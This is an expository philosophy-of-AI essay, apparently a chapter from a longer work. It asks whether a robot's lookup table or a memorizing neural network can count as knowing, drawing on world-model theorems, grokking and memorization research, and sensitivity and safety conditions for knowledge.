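We can use the laws of physics to work out what the kart would do at a different turn, but only if we specify the change exactly. We would take a description of the system at one moment, change the turn in it, and calculate what would happen next. "The same kart at a left turn" is not exact enough, because it fits an enormous number of physical arrangements, which may differ in the position of every molecule of air. Someone has to decide where the kart ends and its environment begins, what to leave unchanged, and which arrangements to average over.

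This is a problem for Flint's aim of defining knowledge in purely physical terms. It's less of a problem for someone with a robot on a bench, since she can move it and has already decided which parts belong to it. Sensitivity and safety depend on similar choices, so the objection doesn't favour either of them over the swap test.

### Must a robust agent have a causal model?

Several recent theorems show that an agent must have certain internal contents if it succeeds across a large set of environments. If they applied to every kind of agent, we could always infer something about an agent's internals from its broad success. Richens and Everitt (2024) of Google DeepMind proved the first of these theorems in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. By a causal model, they mean a diagram of which variables directly affect which others, along with the probabilities that govern them.

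They consider an agent that makes a decision in an environment and receives a score. The theorem has these main assumptions:

- The agent's decision doesn't affect the parts of the environment that determine its score. The delivery robot meets this condition, because driving left doesn't open the left door.
- The best policy is not the same in every version of the environment.
- The agent does well after every local intervention, and after every random mixture of them. A local intervention changes one variable by a rule that ignores the others, such as fixing the lamp to the left or reversing it.
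- Someone tells the agent which intervention has occurred, though it gets no chance to retrain.

Doing well means having low regret, which is the gap between the agent's expected score and the best possible one. If the regret is zero, the agent's policies determine the causal diagram and the probabilities of everything that affects the score in almost all such environments. If the regret is small, they determine an approximation whose error grows in proportion to the regret. The exceptions are finely tuned environments, such as those in which a variable affects the spread of the scores but not their average.

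The proof finds the point at which the agent changes its decision. For example, a simpler robot with no signals, in a building where the left door is open 30% of the time, should drive right. If a caretaker forces the left door open with probability q and otherwise leaves things as they were, the left door is open with probability q + 0.3(1 − q), which reaches one half when q = 2/7. An optimal robot switches from right to left at that value. An observer who didn't know the 30% could calculate it from the switch, since (1/2 − 2/7)/(1 − 2/7) = 0.3. Richens and Everitt use more elaborate mixtures to recover the other probabilities and the causal diagram.

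The direction of causation matters, and correlation alone doesn't reveal it. Suppose the robot can see only the lamp, which usually matches the open door. In one building, the door controls the lamp through a cable. In another, the lamp's switch controls the door. If a visitor turns the switch to the left by hand, the robot should ignore the lamp in the first building and follow it in the second. A robot that does well after every such change must have a policy that fits the correct direction of causation.

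Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that anyone with an accurate enough causal model can work out low-regret policies. They therefore call the agent's policy "informationally equivalent" to an approximate causal model. Their assumption about interventions is very strong, because no real agent has shown it can cope with every possible change to every relevant variable. They expect agents that can handle a narrower range of changes to still reveal part of the model. An agent that adapts without being told about a change could also adapt if told, so the requirement that someone announce the change is less of a weakness than it looks.

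*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) does not assume that the agent knows which change has occurred. It describes a planner that keeps probabilities for both the current state and the version of the environment it might be in. The paper gives a way to build a robust agent with an explicit causal model, but it does not prove that every robust agent has one.

### Many goals in one environment

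A second theorem varies the goals and keeps the environment the same. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, define a world model as an approximation, with bounded error, of the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can fully observe the current state and get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities don't change over time. The agent's policy is deterministic and takes the history so far and a goal as input.

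Goals can have several steps, such as reaching one room and then another, and can offer alternatives, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer. The depth n of a goal is the largest number of steps in any of its alternatives. For every goal up to that depth, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability, where δ is its failure rate relative to an optimal agent. If p is the true probability that an action has a certain result, the theorem guarantees that one can recover an estimate from the policy with an error of at most

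√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For example, if p = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.45 for goals of depth 2, which is nearly useless, but at most about 0.045 for goals of depth 101. Even an agent that often fails must therefore encode an accurate model if it does well enough relative to the optimum on very long goals. The guarantee is weak for rare outcomes, because an error that is small in absolute terms can be larger than the probability itself.

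The proof offers the agent a choice of two bets. Suppose an action opens a gate 90% of the time. The agent starts by pressing one of two buttons. The first commits it to opening the gate at most k times in 100 tries, and the second commits it to opening the gate more than k times in 100 tries. The second bet is better when k is 89 or less, and the first is better when k is 90 or more, so an optimal agent switches buttons at k = 90. An observer who knows only the agent's policy can therefore infer that the probability is about 0.9, even if the agent never states it.

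Agents that pursue only immediate results need no such model. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals it must reach in the next state, one can learn nothing about the probabilities from its policy. They construct a policy that is optimal for all these goals whatever the probabilities are.

They also tested the method in random environments with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals of every depth, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and their error shrank at about the predicted rate as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This is encouraging, but these environments are much smaller than those outside a laboratory.

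### Extensions and criticisms from 2026

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents with random policies and to environments they can't fully observe. For random policies, the result requires a failure rate below one half and gives a less accurate estimate. Cifuentes also proves a version for less general agents, which need to handle only goals with two alternatives.

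*World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that if an agent doesn't meet the performance requirement over the relevant goals, one can construct a different model of the environment under which the same policy would still perform acceptably. We then can't tell from watching the agent which model is right for every action and state. The paper instead offers guarantees for particular transitions, because general agents tend to be nearly optimal only at bottlenecks and other points where a decision matters most. This seems to describe most agents better than uniform competence at every goal does.

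Another criticism is that the class of goals in the original theorem is unnatural. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) raises this objection and considers a policy that is optimal for a single reward. Such a policy usually reveals only part of the environment, so the paper measures how much. For example, suppose the delivery robot is equally likely to be in either of two kinds of building, one where the sound always marks the open door and one where the lamp does. The best table is different in each, so seeing the table gives one bit of information about the building, but nothing about how often the less reliable signal is wrong.

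### Would a large enough table count?

The robot's complete table doesn't qualify under either theorem. It has instructions for only one goal and none for changes in how the signals work. Its rows would also be the same if the lamp were wrong in 40% of deliveries instead of 10%, so nobody could recover the lamp's error rate from them.

A larger table could qualify, because both theorems concern the agent's policy and neither restricts how the agent produces it. Richens and Everitt's agent must handle a continuous range of mixtures. No finite table can match them all exactly, but one that rounded the probabilities to the nearest hundredth could still keep its regret low. For the second theorem, a table would need a separate entry for each goal at each stage. Cifuentes notes that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so a complete table soon becomes impossible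 to store.

However, the proof by Richens and colleagues uses only a small subset of these goals. For 100 bets about one action in an environment of 20 states, a table that lists an opening move and a later move for each bet in each state needs 4,000 entries. An observer could recover the action's probability from this table as well as from a planner. The impossibility of a complete table is therefore no reason to deny that an ordinary one can encode part of a world model.

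Whether to call this a world model depends partly on the definition. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use the term for many things, from models that predict the effects of actions to video generators and learned simulators. Under the definition by Richens and colleagues, the table has a world model because the probabilities can be recovered from it. This standard is much more demanding than the one in an older result called the good regulator theorem, where a "model" may be a policy that gives the same action in every state, so even always-left could qualify.

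Richens and colleagues say they draw no conclusions about what an agent knows or whether it uses the model to plan. This caution is justified for the table. An engineer who extracts the probability from its 4,000 entries can use it to plan for a goal that isn't on the list, but the table would need new rows to handle that goal. The delivery robot's table would also need new rows if its owner wanted the robot to avoid the open door.

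## Whether a memorizing network knows

A memorizing network is a neural network that answers its training examples correctly but has not learned a rule that extends to new ones. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the outputs match the examples. The trained network can behave like the robot's partial table, with correct answers for the cases in the training data and a fallback for everything else, even though nobody wrote a list.

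### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) randomly labeled every photograph in a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks. A frog was then as likely to be labeled "truck" as "frog". A network with about 1.65 million weights still learned the assigned label for every training photograph. On new photographs it named the true class 9.78% of the time, which is no better than guessing. The same network reached 85.75% when trained on the true labels. In a larger experiment with about a million photographs and 1,000 classes, a network reproduced 95.2% of the random labels.

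One network can memorize some examples and learn a rule from others. When Zhang and colleagues randomized some of the labels, the networks memorized the random ones and still learned the pattern in the rest, though accuracy on new pictures fell steadily as the share of random labels rose.

"Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization" proves that a simple network needs only 2n + d weights to give any chosen outputs for n examples of d numbers each. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has three numbers per pixel, or 3,072 in total, so 50,000 of them require 2 × 50,000 + 3,072 = 103,072 weights. The construction first gives each example its own position on a line. It then adds one unit per example, in order along the line, and each new unit corrects the output at its own example without changing the outputs at earlier ones. The resulting network is very close to a lookup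 table, except that it also gives an output for every position between the examples.

The training data do not determine what a memorizing network does on other inputs. According to *Memorization in image classification* (2026), networks that perfectly memorize the same random labels still differ substantially on inputs they have not seen. Unlike the "go left" fallback that an engineer chose for the robot's partial table, a memorizing network's output on unseen inputs is a by-product of training.

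### How much a network can memorize

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measure memorization in bits. They trained small language models on strings of 64 tokens (units of text), each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Writing down a string takes 64 × 11 = 704 bits. A model that has memorized the string predicts its tokens with high probability, so someone who has the model needs fewer bits to specify it. The number of bits saved is the amount memorized. Because the strings are random, learning one doesn't help predict another, so the whole saving must come from memorization.

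As Morris and colleagues added strings, the total saving rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. For a model with 6.86 million weights, that was about 25 million bits, enough for roughly 36,000 strings. Their figure is a lower bound, since training may not find the best possible weights.

Measuring memorization in ordinary text requires subtracting what a model could have predicted from general patterns. For example, a model that prints the digits of 2^100 may have calculated them. One method compares the model with a reference model that has learned from much more data, and counts as "unintended memorization" only the amount by which the model compresses the text further than the reference model does.

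Morris and colleagues describe this as measuring how much a model "knows" about a piece of data. It resembles mutual information, which Flint rejected because it also counts raw data that a system never uses. But the saving comes from the model's predictions, so the stored information must at least affect its output. The go-kart that recorded everything and drove by bumping into walls would have scored zero on a comparable test of its steering.

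### From memorized sums to a rule

Researchers can watch a network move from memorizing to using a rule by training it on arithmetic. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to add modulo 113. This means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained it on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, about 3,830, and kept the rest for testing.

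The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on pairs it had not seen. Nanda and colleagues kept training it on the same pairs, and after about 10,000 passes its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

They then examined the weights to find out what the network was doing. It represents each number as a rotation, adds two numbers by combining their rotations, and tests each possible answer by rotating back. A candidate answer c receives the score

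cos(w(a + b − c)),

where w is a multiple of 2π/113. The score is 1 for the correct answer and lower for every other. One multiple separates the candidates poorly, however. With w = 14 × 2π/113, the correct answer to 100 + 50 scores 1, but 45 scores 0.998. With w = 35 × 2π/113, 45 scores only −0.99. The network in the main experiment added up the scores for five multiples (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, 37 gets a total of 5 and 45 gets about 1.4.

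The best evidence that the network relies on this rule is that performance fell to chance when Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies, as they call these multiples, and improved slightly when they removed all the other frequencies instead.

The network also changed less suddenly than its accuracy did. After it had memorized the training pairs, the mechanism for the rule grew gradually alongside the memorized answers. Accuracy on unseen pairs jumped only later, as weight decay, a training setting that pushes weights towards zero, removed the memorized answers. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) replicates the result and attributes the poor performance before the jump to interference from the memorized answers.

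*Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes later research by Zhong and colleagues in which transformers used either of two algorithms for this task, a "Clock" that resembles how people read a clock face and a less familiar "Pizza". Two networks can therefore learn different rules and still give the same answer to every sum.

The network switched to a rule even though it had room to memorize every answer. Choosing one of 113 answers takes about 6.8 bits, so the full table of 12,769 answers takes about 87,000 bits. Based on the dimensions in the paper, the network has nearly 230,000 weights. Morris and colleagues measured a capacity of 3.6 bits per weight, though on a different task, and at that rate the network could have stored the table about nine times over. Nanda and colleagues found that grokking didn't occur without a setting such as weight decay. By contrast, Morris and colleagues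 found that models trained on ordinary text began to generalize when the data exceeded their capacity.

So size cannot always rule out a lookup table. Block's conversation table would not fit in the universe, but a network of this size that adds perfectly modulo 113 might still contain only a table.

### Three networks under the conditions

We can apply the conditions to the network at its memorizing stage, to the same network after it has learned the rule, and to an imagined network that has memorized all 12,769 pairs.

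100 + 50 is necessarily 37 modulo 113, so a correct answer meets Nozick's third condition automatically. The sum of whichever pair the network receives is a more useful fact, because somebody could have entered a different pair. Suppose all pairs are equally likely, and the memorizing network spreads its answers to unseen pairs evenly over the 113 possibilities. When the sum is not 37, the probability that the network does not answer 37 is 1 − 0.7/113, or about 0.99. When the sum is 37, the probability that it answers 37 is 0.3 + 0.7/113, or about 0.31.

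Roush's version of tracking requires both numbers to be high. The memorizing network fails in the opposite way from the always-left controller, which scored 0 and 1. The network rarely outputs 37 when the sum is something else, but it does not output 37 for most of the sums that equal 37.

Whether a memorized answer is safe depends on what counts as the method. If the method is using the whole network, and someone could easily have entered another pair of numbers, the network could easily have been wrong, so its answer is unsafe under Pritchard's extended condition. If the method is using one stored answer, the answer is safe. Hirvelä's proposal gave a reason to treat the robot's whole table as one method, since every row answers the same question, which door is open. The proposal also gives a reason to treat each of the network's stored answers as a separate method, and so to count the answer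 as safe, because 100 + 50 and 100 + 51 are different questions, like the child's seven eights and six nines.

| Condition | Memorizing stage | After learning the rule | All pairs memorized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick's third condition, for the sum of two given numbers | met automatically | met automatically | met automatically |
| Roush's two probabilities, for the sum of the pair received | 0.99 and 0.31 | nearly 1 and nearly 1 | 1 and 1 |
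| Safety, whole network as method | unsafe | safe, apart from rare errors | safe |
| Safety, only errors on the same question | safe | safe | safe |
| Success across all 12,769 pairs | 31% | nearly 100% | 100% |

None of the conditions gives the network with the rule an advantage over the one that has memorized everything, because they count against memorization only when it leaves gaps. Adding a new environment doesn't give the rule an advantage either. Neither network can receive the number 113, since the inputs only cover 0 to 112. If the correct answers switched to subtraction, both networks would be right only when the second number was 0, which is one pair in 113.

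*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the change in Nanda and colleagues' network as a transition "from rote memorization to principled understanding". Supporting that description requires looking at how the network produces its answers. Budding (2025) argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that language models can acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it in 1990. Roughly, Davies requires one internal state to be the common cause of all the outputs that a rule covers.

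The network that has learned the rule seems to meet this requirement, because removing five frequencies ruins its answers to every kind of pair. Deleting any one row from a pure lookup table would leave the other 12,768 answers intact. Davies's requirement therefore separates the two networks, but it is a condition on their internal processing. Block thought a definition of intelligence needed a condition of this kind, and an action-based definition of knowledge doesn't include one.

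### Facts that can only be stored

Nobody can work out from a rule that a town's botanical garden is in Mill Lane, so a gardener who knows the address has stored it, as has a language model that gives it correctly. Under Morris and colleagues' definition, the address would count largely as unintended memorization, because a reference model could not predict it from general patterns. The word "unintended" reflects a concern with leaking training data, but a model should store the address if people want directions from it.

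Suppose the garden had been in Station Road instead. With the same weights, the model would still have answered "Mill Lane", so its answer, like the always-left controller's choice, is not sensitive. The answer may still be safe, since gardens rarely move, just as always-left was safe when a caretaker had bolted the right door.

But the weights depend on the training texts. If the garden had been in Station Road, the local guidebooks would have listed it there, training would have produced different weights, and the model would have answered "Station Road". So the answer is sensitive to the truth if the method includes training.

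When we ask what a model would answer if a stored fact had been different, it is fairer to let its training differ too. If we held the gardener's brain fixed and moved the garden, she too would give the wrong address, and by that standard nobody would know anything from memory. Nozick's method is the way a person came to have a belief, which for a remembered address includes learning it. Including training doesn't make an outdated answer count as knowledge. If the garden moves after training ends, both the gardener and the model will keep giving the old address until they learn of the move.

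Researchers already run a version of this comparison. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao et al., 2025) describes a measure called counterfactual memorization, which compares a model trained on a certain example with one trained without it. Retraining a large model for every example would take too much computation, so researchers leave out whole groups of examples at once.

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, propose a stricter measure. They train a model without the string and record its lowest loss on that string, where loss measures how badly the model predicts it. They count the string as memorized only if a model that trained on it does better than this. The score is

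(lowest loss without the string − loss with the string) / lowest loss without the string.

If the lowest loss without the string is 2 and the loss with it is 0.5, the score is 0.75. Many models can count from 1 to 1,000 without having seen that exact list, so they need not rely much on memory to recite it correctly. A model that could only predict the garden's address at chance without the guidebook would score close to 1 if it learned the address perfectly.

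The choice of measure affects which strings a model appears to memorize first. Ghosh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on an artificial language and tracked three strings of different frequency. On a simple recall test, the model memorized the most common string first and the rarest last. Both measures that compare training with and without the string gave the opposite order, because the model could learn much of the most common string from the other strings.

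These experiments remove a text, whereas sensitivity concerns what would have happened if the text had been different. To test that directly, a researcher could change the address in every guidebook, retrain the model and ask it again. This would show only that the answer depends on the guidebooks. The guidebooks must also depend on where the garden is. If their author had invented an address and happened to be right, the model would be like the traveller who reached Larissa because an informant who tried to mislead them was mistaken.

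Hila (2025), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, describes models as reliably transmitting information that people have already justified. On that view, the model resembles Jenny's informant at the railway station, except that it may never have checked its answer for itself. The answer can be a good source of knowledge for the person who asks, whether or not we say the model knows it too.

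If Zhang and colleagues had happened to label a certain photograph "frog" instead of "truck", the random-label network would have learned to output "frog". Its answers track the experimenters' list of labels but not the contents of the pictures. Anyone who thinks memory can be knowledge should therefore accept that the network knows the list.

Taking training into consideration can also count against a network. Nanda and colleagues trained on 30% of the pairs, so they could easily have left out 100 + 50. The network would then probably have got that sum wrong at its memorizing stage. A stored answer that was safe with the weights fixed becomes unsafe if we also consider other selections of training pairs. Charlie was similarly lucky to pick the one good repair manual, and people tended not to hold that luck against him.

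### The swap between training and use

In Flint's environment-swap test, the first environment can also be the one where the robot trains, and the second the one where it is used. Suppose the robot fills in its own table by training in a building where the lamp and the sound always mark the open door. It fills in the two rows of the partial table and goes left on any other observation. It is then used in a second building, where the sound still comes from the open door but the lamp always marks the closed one.

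After the move, the lamp and the sound always disagree. The table has no row for either combination, and its fallback finds the open door half the time. A robot that trained in the second building has a correct row for each combination and always succeeds. The swap therefore lowers the first robot's success rate by 50 percentage points, which would count under Flint's test as a sign that it had accumulated knowledge of the first building.

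That conclusion needs another comparison, because the loss alone doesn't show that training left anything behind. A robot whose memory failed throughout its stay in the first building would have an empty table and would also score 50% after the move. But in the first building, the trained robot scores 100% and the other robot 50%, and this difference is due to what the trained robot stored.

Retraining would remove the loss in either case. A language model's weights usually stay fixed while people use it, so a loss like the robot's can occur whenever the world changes after training. A change of prime minister, as in the example of Block's updated machine, is an everyday case.

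### Does selection do the same for reflexes?

If a network's training can make its answers sensitive, natural selection can seemingly do the same for a reflex. A frog snaps at small dark moving things because they were usually food for its ancestors. If such things had usually been poisonous, frogs that snapped at them would have left fewer offspring, and today's frogs would probably behave differently. If selection counts as part of the method, snapping is sensitive to the fact that such things are usually food.

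This parallel seems right to me in principle, but it supports the case for the reflex less than it first appears to. Selection makes the frog's snap depend on a general fact that lasted for many generations, but not on whether the particular object in front of the frog is food or a lead pellet. Training, by contrast, can fit a network to a single garden's address from one season's guidebooks.

Dretske's distinction between selection and learning is hard to apply to a neural network. Training looks like learning because it changes the weights of a single network, but the weights usually stay fixed once people start to use it, so its behavior then looks like a reflex. Whether the network counts as a learner depends on whether its lifetime begins with the first training step or with the first user, and an action-based definition of knowledge doesn't settle when it begins.

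### Instrumental knowledge

Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, grant language models "instrumental knowledge", which they define by abilities and distinguish from the worldly knowledge that people ordinarily have. By this definition, the memorizing network seems to have instrumental knowledge of 3,830 sums. The wasp in Wooldridge's story may also have instrumental knowledge, as long as her cricket stays where she left it. Silvia has no instrumental knowledge of the time, because reading a stopped clock is not an ability to tell the time.

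This is a sensible way to give memorizing systems some credit without treating them like people. But it leaves the main question open, because it doesn't specify how broad an ability must be to count as knowledge, and the three networks above differ in how broad their abilities are.

Other philosophers and psychologists deny that language models know anything. In *LLMs don't know anything*, Goddu, Noë and Thompson argue that a map does not know the way home and an abacus is not clever at arithmetic, because both are tools and the knowledge belongs to the people who make and use them. They regard language models as tools of the same kind, which perform our tasks and have no tasks of their own.

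The comparison best fits the ship's map before anyone reads it. Unlike a map, the delivery robot reads its own signals and drives itself. Goddu and colleagues could reply that delivering parcels is our goal, not the robot's. But that would disqualify the planner from knowing as well as the table, so it isn't an argument against memorization in particular.

They also object to the word "instrumental", which psychologists use for what people and animals learn about the results of their own actions. Someone who watches a repeating sequence of green, yellow and red light on a wall can predict the next colour without knowing that a traffic light outside produces it, or what would change it. This is a stronger objection. It matches a point behind Richens and Everitt's theorem, that correlation alone does not reveal which way causation runs, and a system can predict successfully without finding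 out. But the objection concerns knowledge of causes, and a person can know that the next light will be green without knowing why.

### Altering the problem

An outsider can look for gaps in what a network has memorized by changing a problem slightly. Xie and colleagues count a network as memorizing when it solves familiar logic puzzles with high accuracy but does much worse on slight variations of them. In the arithmetic example, changing 100 + 50 to 100 + 51 would often expose the network at its memorizing stage, but it would never expose the imagined network that has memorized every pair.

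Kale and Nadadur (2025), in *Mirage of Mastery*, apply the principle to what models claim they can do. They had four models write science, technology, engineering and medical tasks that the models judged feasible. They then altered each task in three ways, by replacing technical terms, translating the instructions and changing the numbers by about 15%. On average, the models called between 46% and 79% of the altered tasks infeasible.

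Kale and Nadadur conclude that memorized solutions had inflated the models' confidence. Their results show that the models' judgements were unstable, but are weaker evidence that memorization was the cause. They did not check whether the original tasks were in the training data, and they measured the models' judgements of feasibility, not their ability to solve the tasks. A change of 15% can also make a sound problem impossible, and they checked only a tenth of the altered tasks by hand. The models, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are well behind current ones.

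To test whether a model knows a stored fact, a tester has to change the question and keep the fact the same, because a model can know where one garden is without knowing where another is. Ma, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Memorization ≠ Understanding* with 500 invented facts, such as that a film director called Paxton presented a new film idea to a producer called Helen and an actor called Blake. They worded each fact in ten ways and trained ten models on all 5,000 sentences.

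When Ma and colleagues gave the models the beginning of a training sentence, the models completed it exactly 76% to 87% of the time. When the models had to complete a sentence about who had filled a certain role, such as the director who presented the idea to Helen and Blake, only 10% to 24% of their answers matched. Training on some of these role questions, to teach the models the format, raised the match rate on the rest to between 16% and 31%.

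These models resemble the person who memorized replies in Chinese, since they can produce a sentence but mostly can't use its contents to answer another question. The result may not extend to facts that appear in many different texts. The models were small, with at most 14 billion weights, and trained on one narrow set of sentences. Some of the questions also asked for a name that came first in the training sentence, and models are known to have trouble recalling facts in reverse order. Even so, the experiment shows that a model can succeed 80% of the time on one form of a question and 20% of the time on another. A tester who used only the first form would have greatly overestimated the models' usable knowledge.

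Memorization can also distort tests that were not designed to study it. In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and at least 82 of them (59.4%) had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions.

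These faults affect the score in opposite directions, since a model may pass by remembering the original solution or fail despite finding a correct one. If a test accepts only the original solution, remembering it may even be the easiest way to pass. The success rate on such a set is therefore a poor guide to how well a model can solve new problems, and an action-based definition of knowledge that relies on it will be wrong in both kinds of case.

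### What there is to extract

Someone who distrusts a pure lookup table's answers can't look for knowledge elsewhere inside it, because it contains only inputs and their answers. The robot's complete table pairs signals with actions and has no separate record of which door is open. If a prankster reversed the actions in its four rows, the robot would always drive to the closed door. An engineer could still use the robot to find the open door, but only if she already knew about the prank. If a complete table has knowledge, asking it every question extracts all of that knowledge.

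A network that answers from memory can still contain information that doesn't appear in its answers. *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022) describes networks trained on entirely random labels, but with varied copies of each picture, such as cropped ones. All the layers except the last few learned features useful for recognizing real objects, and only the last few fitted the random labels. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, in networks trained on shuffled labels, a probe (a simple classifier that takes a network's inner activity as its input) could identify the true classes of new pictures better than the network's own output did.

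A probe's success does not establish that these networks knew what was in the pictures. Someone has to fit the probe, and if she uses true labels, part of the success may come from her. The network with a probe is like the ship's map with a navigator. Comparing the result with that of the same probe on an untrained network would show how much the training had contributed, but not that the network itself could use the information.

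What someone extracting knowledge from a model should look for depends on which condition for knowledge she accepts. If she requires sensitivity with the weights fixed, the model knows no addresses, and its stored record of the garden is not what she is looking for, which makes this condition unhelpful to anyone who wants directions. If she also counts sensitivity that comes through training, the stored address qualifies, but she must check the guidebooks before relying on it, because a model stores false addresses in the same way as true ones.

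To judge safety in a network at the memorizing stage, an evaluator needs to separate the stored answers from the fallback ones, which look the same from outside. She could do this with the training list. Without it, she could compare several networks trained on the same examples, since memorizing networks tend to agree on those examples and differ elsewhere. However, agreement would not show whether a stored answer was true.

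Success across environments depends on outputs, so measuring it can miss a rule that is already inside a network. Nanda and colleagues found such a rule in their network before its accuracy jumped. When they removed every frequency except the five, the error fell steadily over training, while the full network still answered unseen pairs poorly. During that period the network might answer 100 + 51 wrongly even though part of it was already computing the correct answer, 38 (modulo 113).

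Judged by its answers, the network did not know that sum. A defender who defines knowledge as a capacity to act could say that it did, but would have to accept that removing the other frequencies is a fair way to reveal the capacity. Removing them seems closer to replacing the robot's broken wheel than to correcting its table, because the engineer removes interference and supplies no answers. But she has to know which five frequencies to keep, and Nanda and colleagues identified them by studying the network after it had learned the rule.
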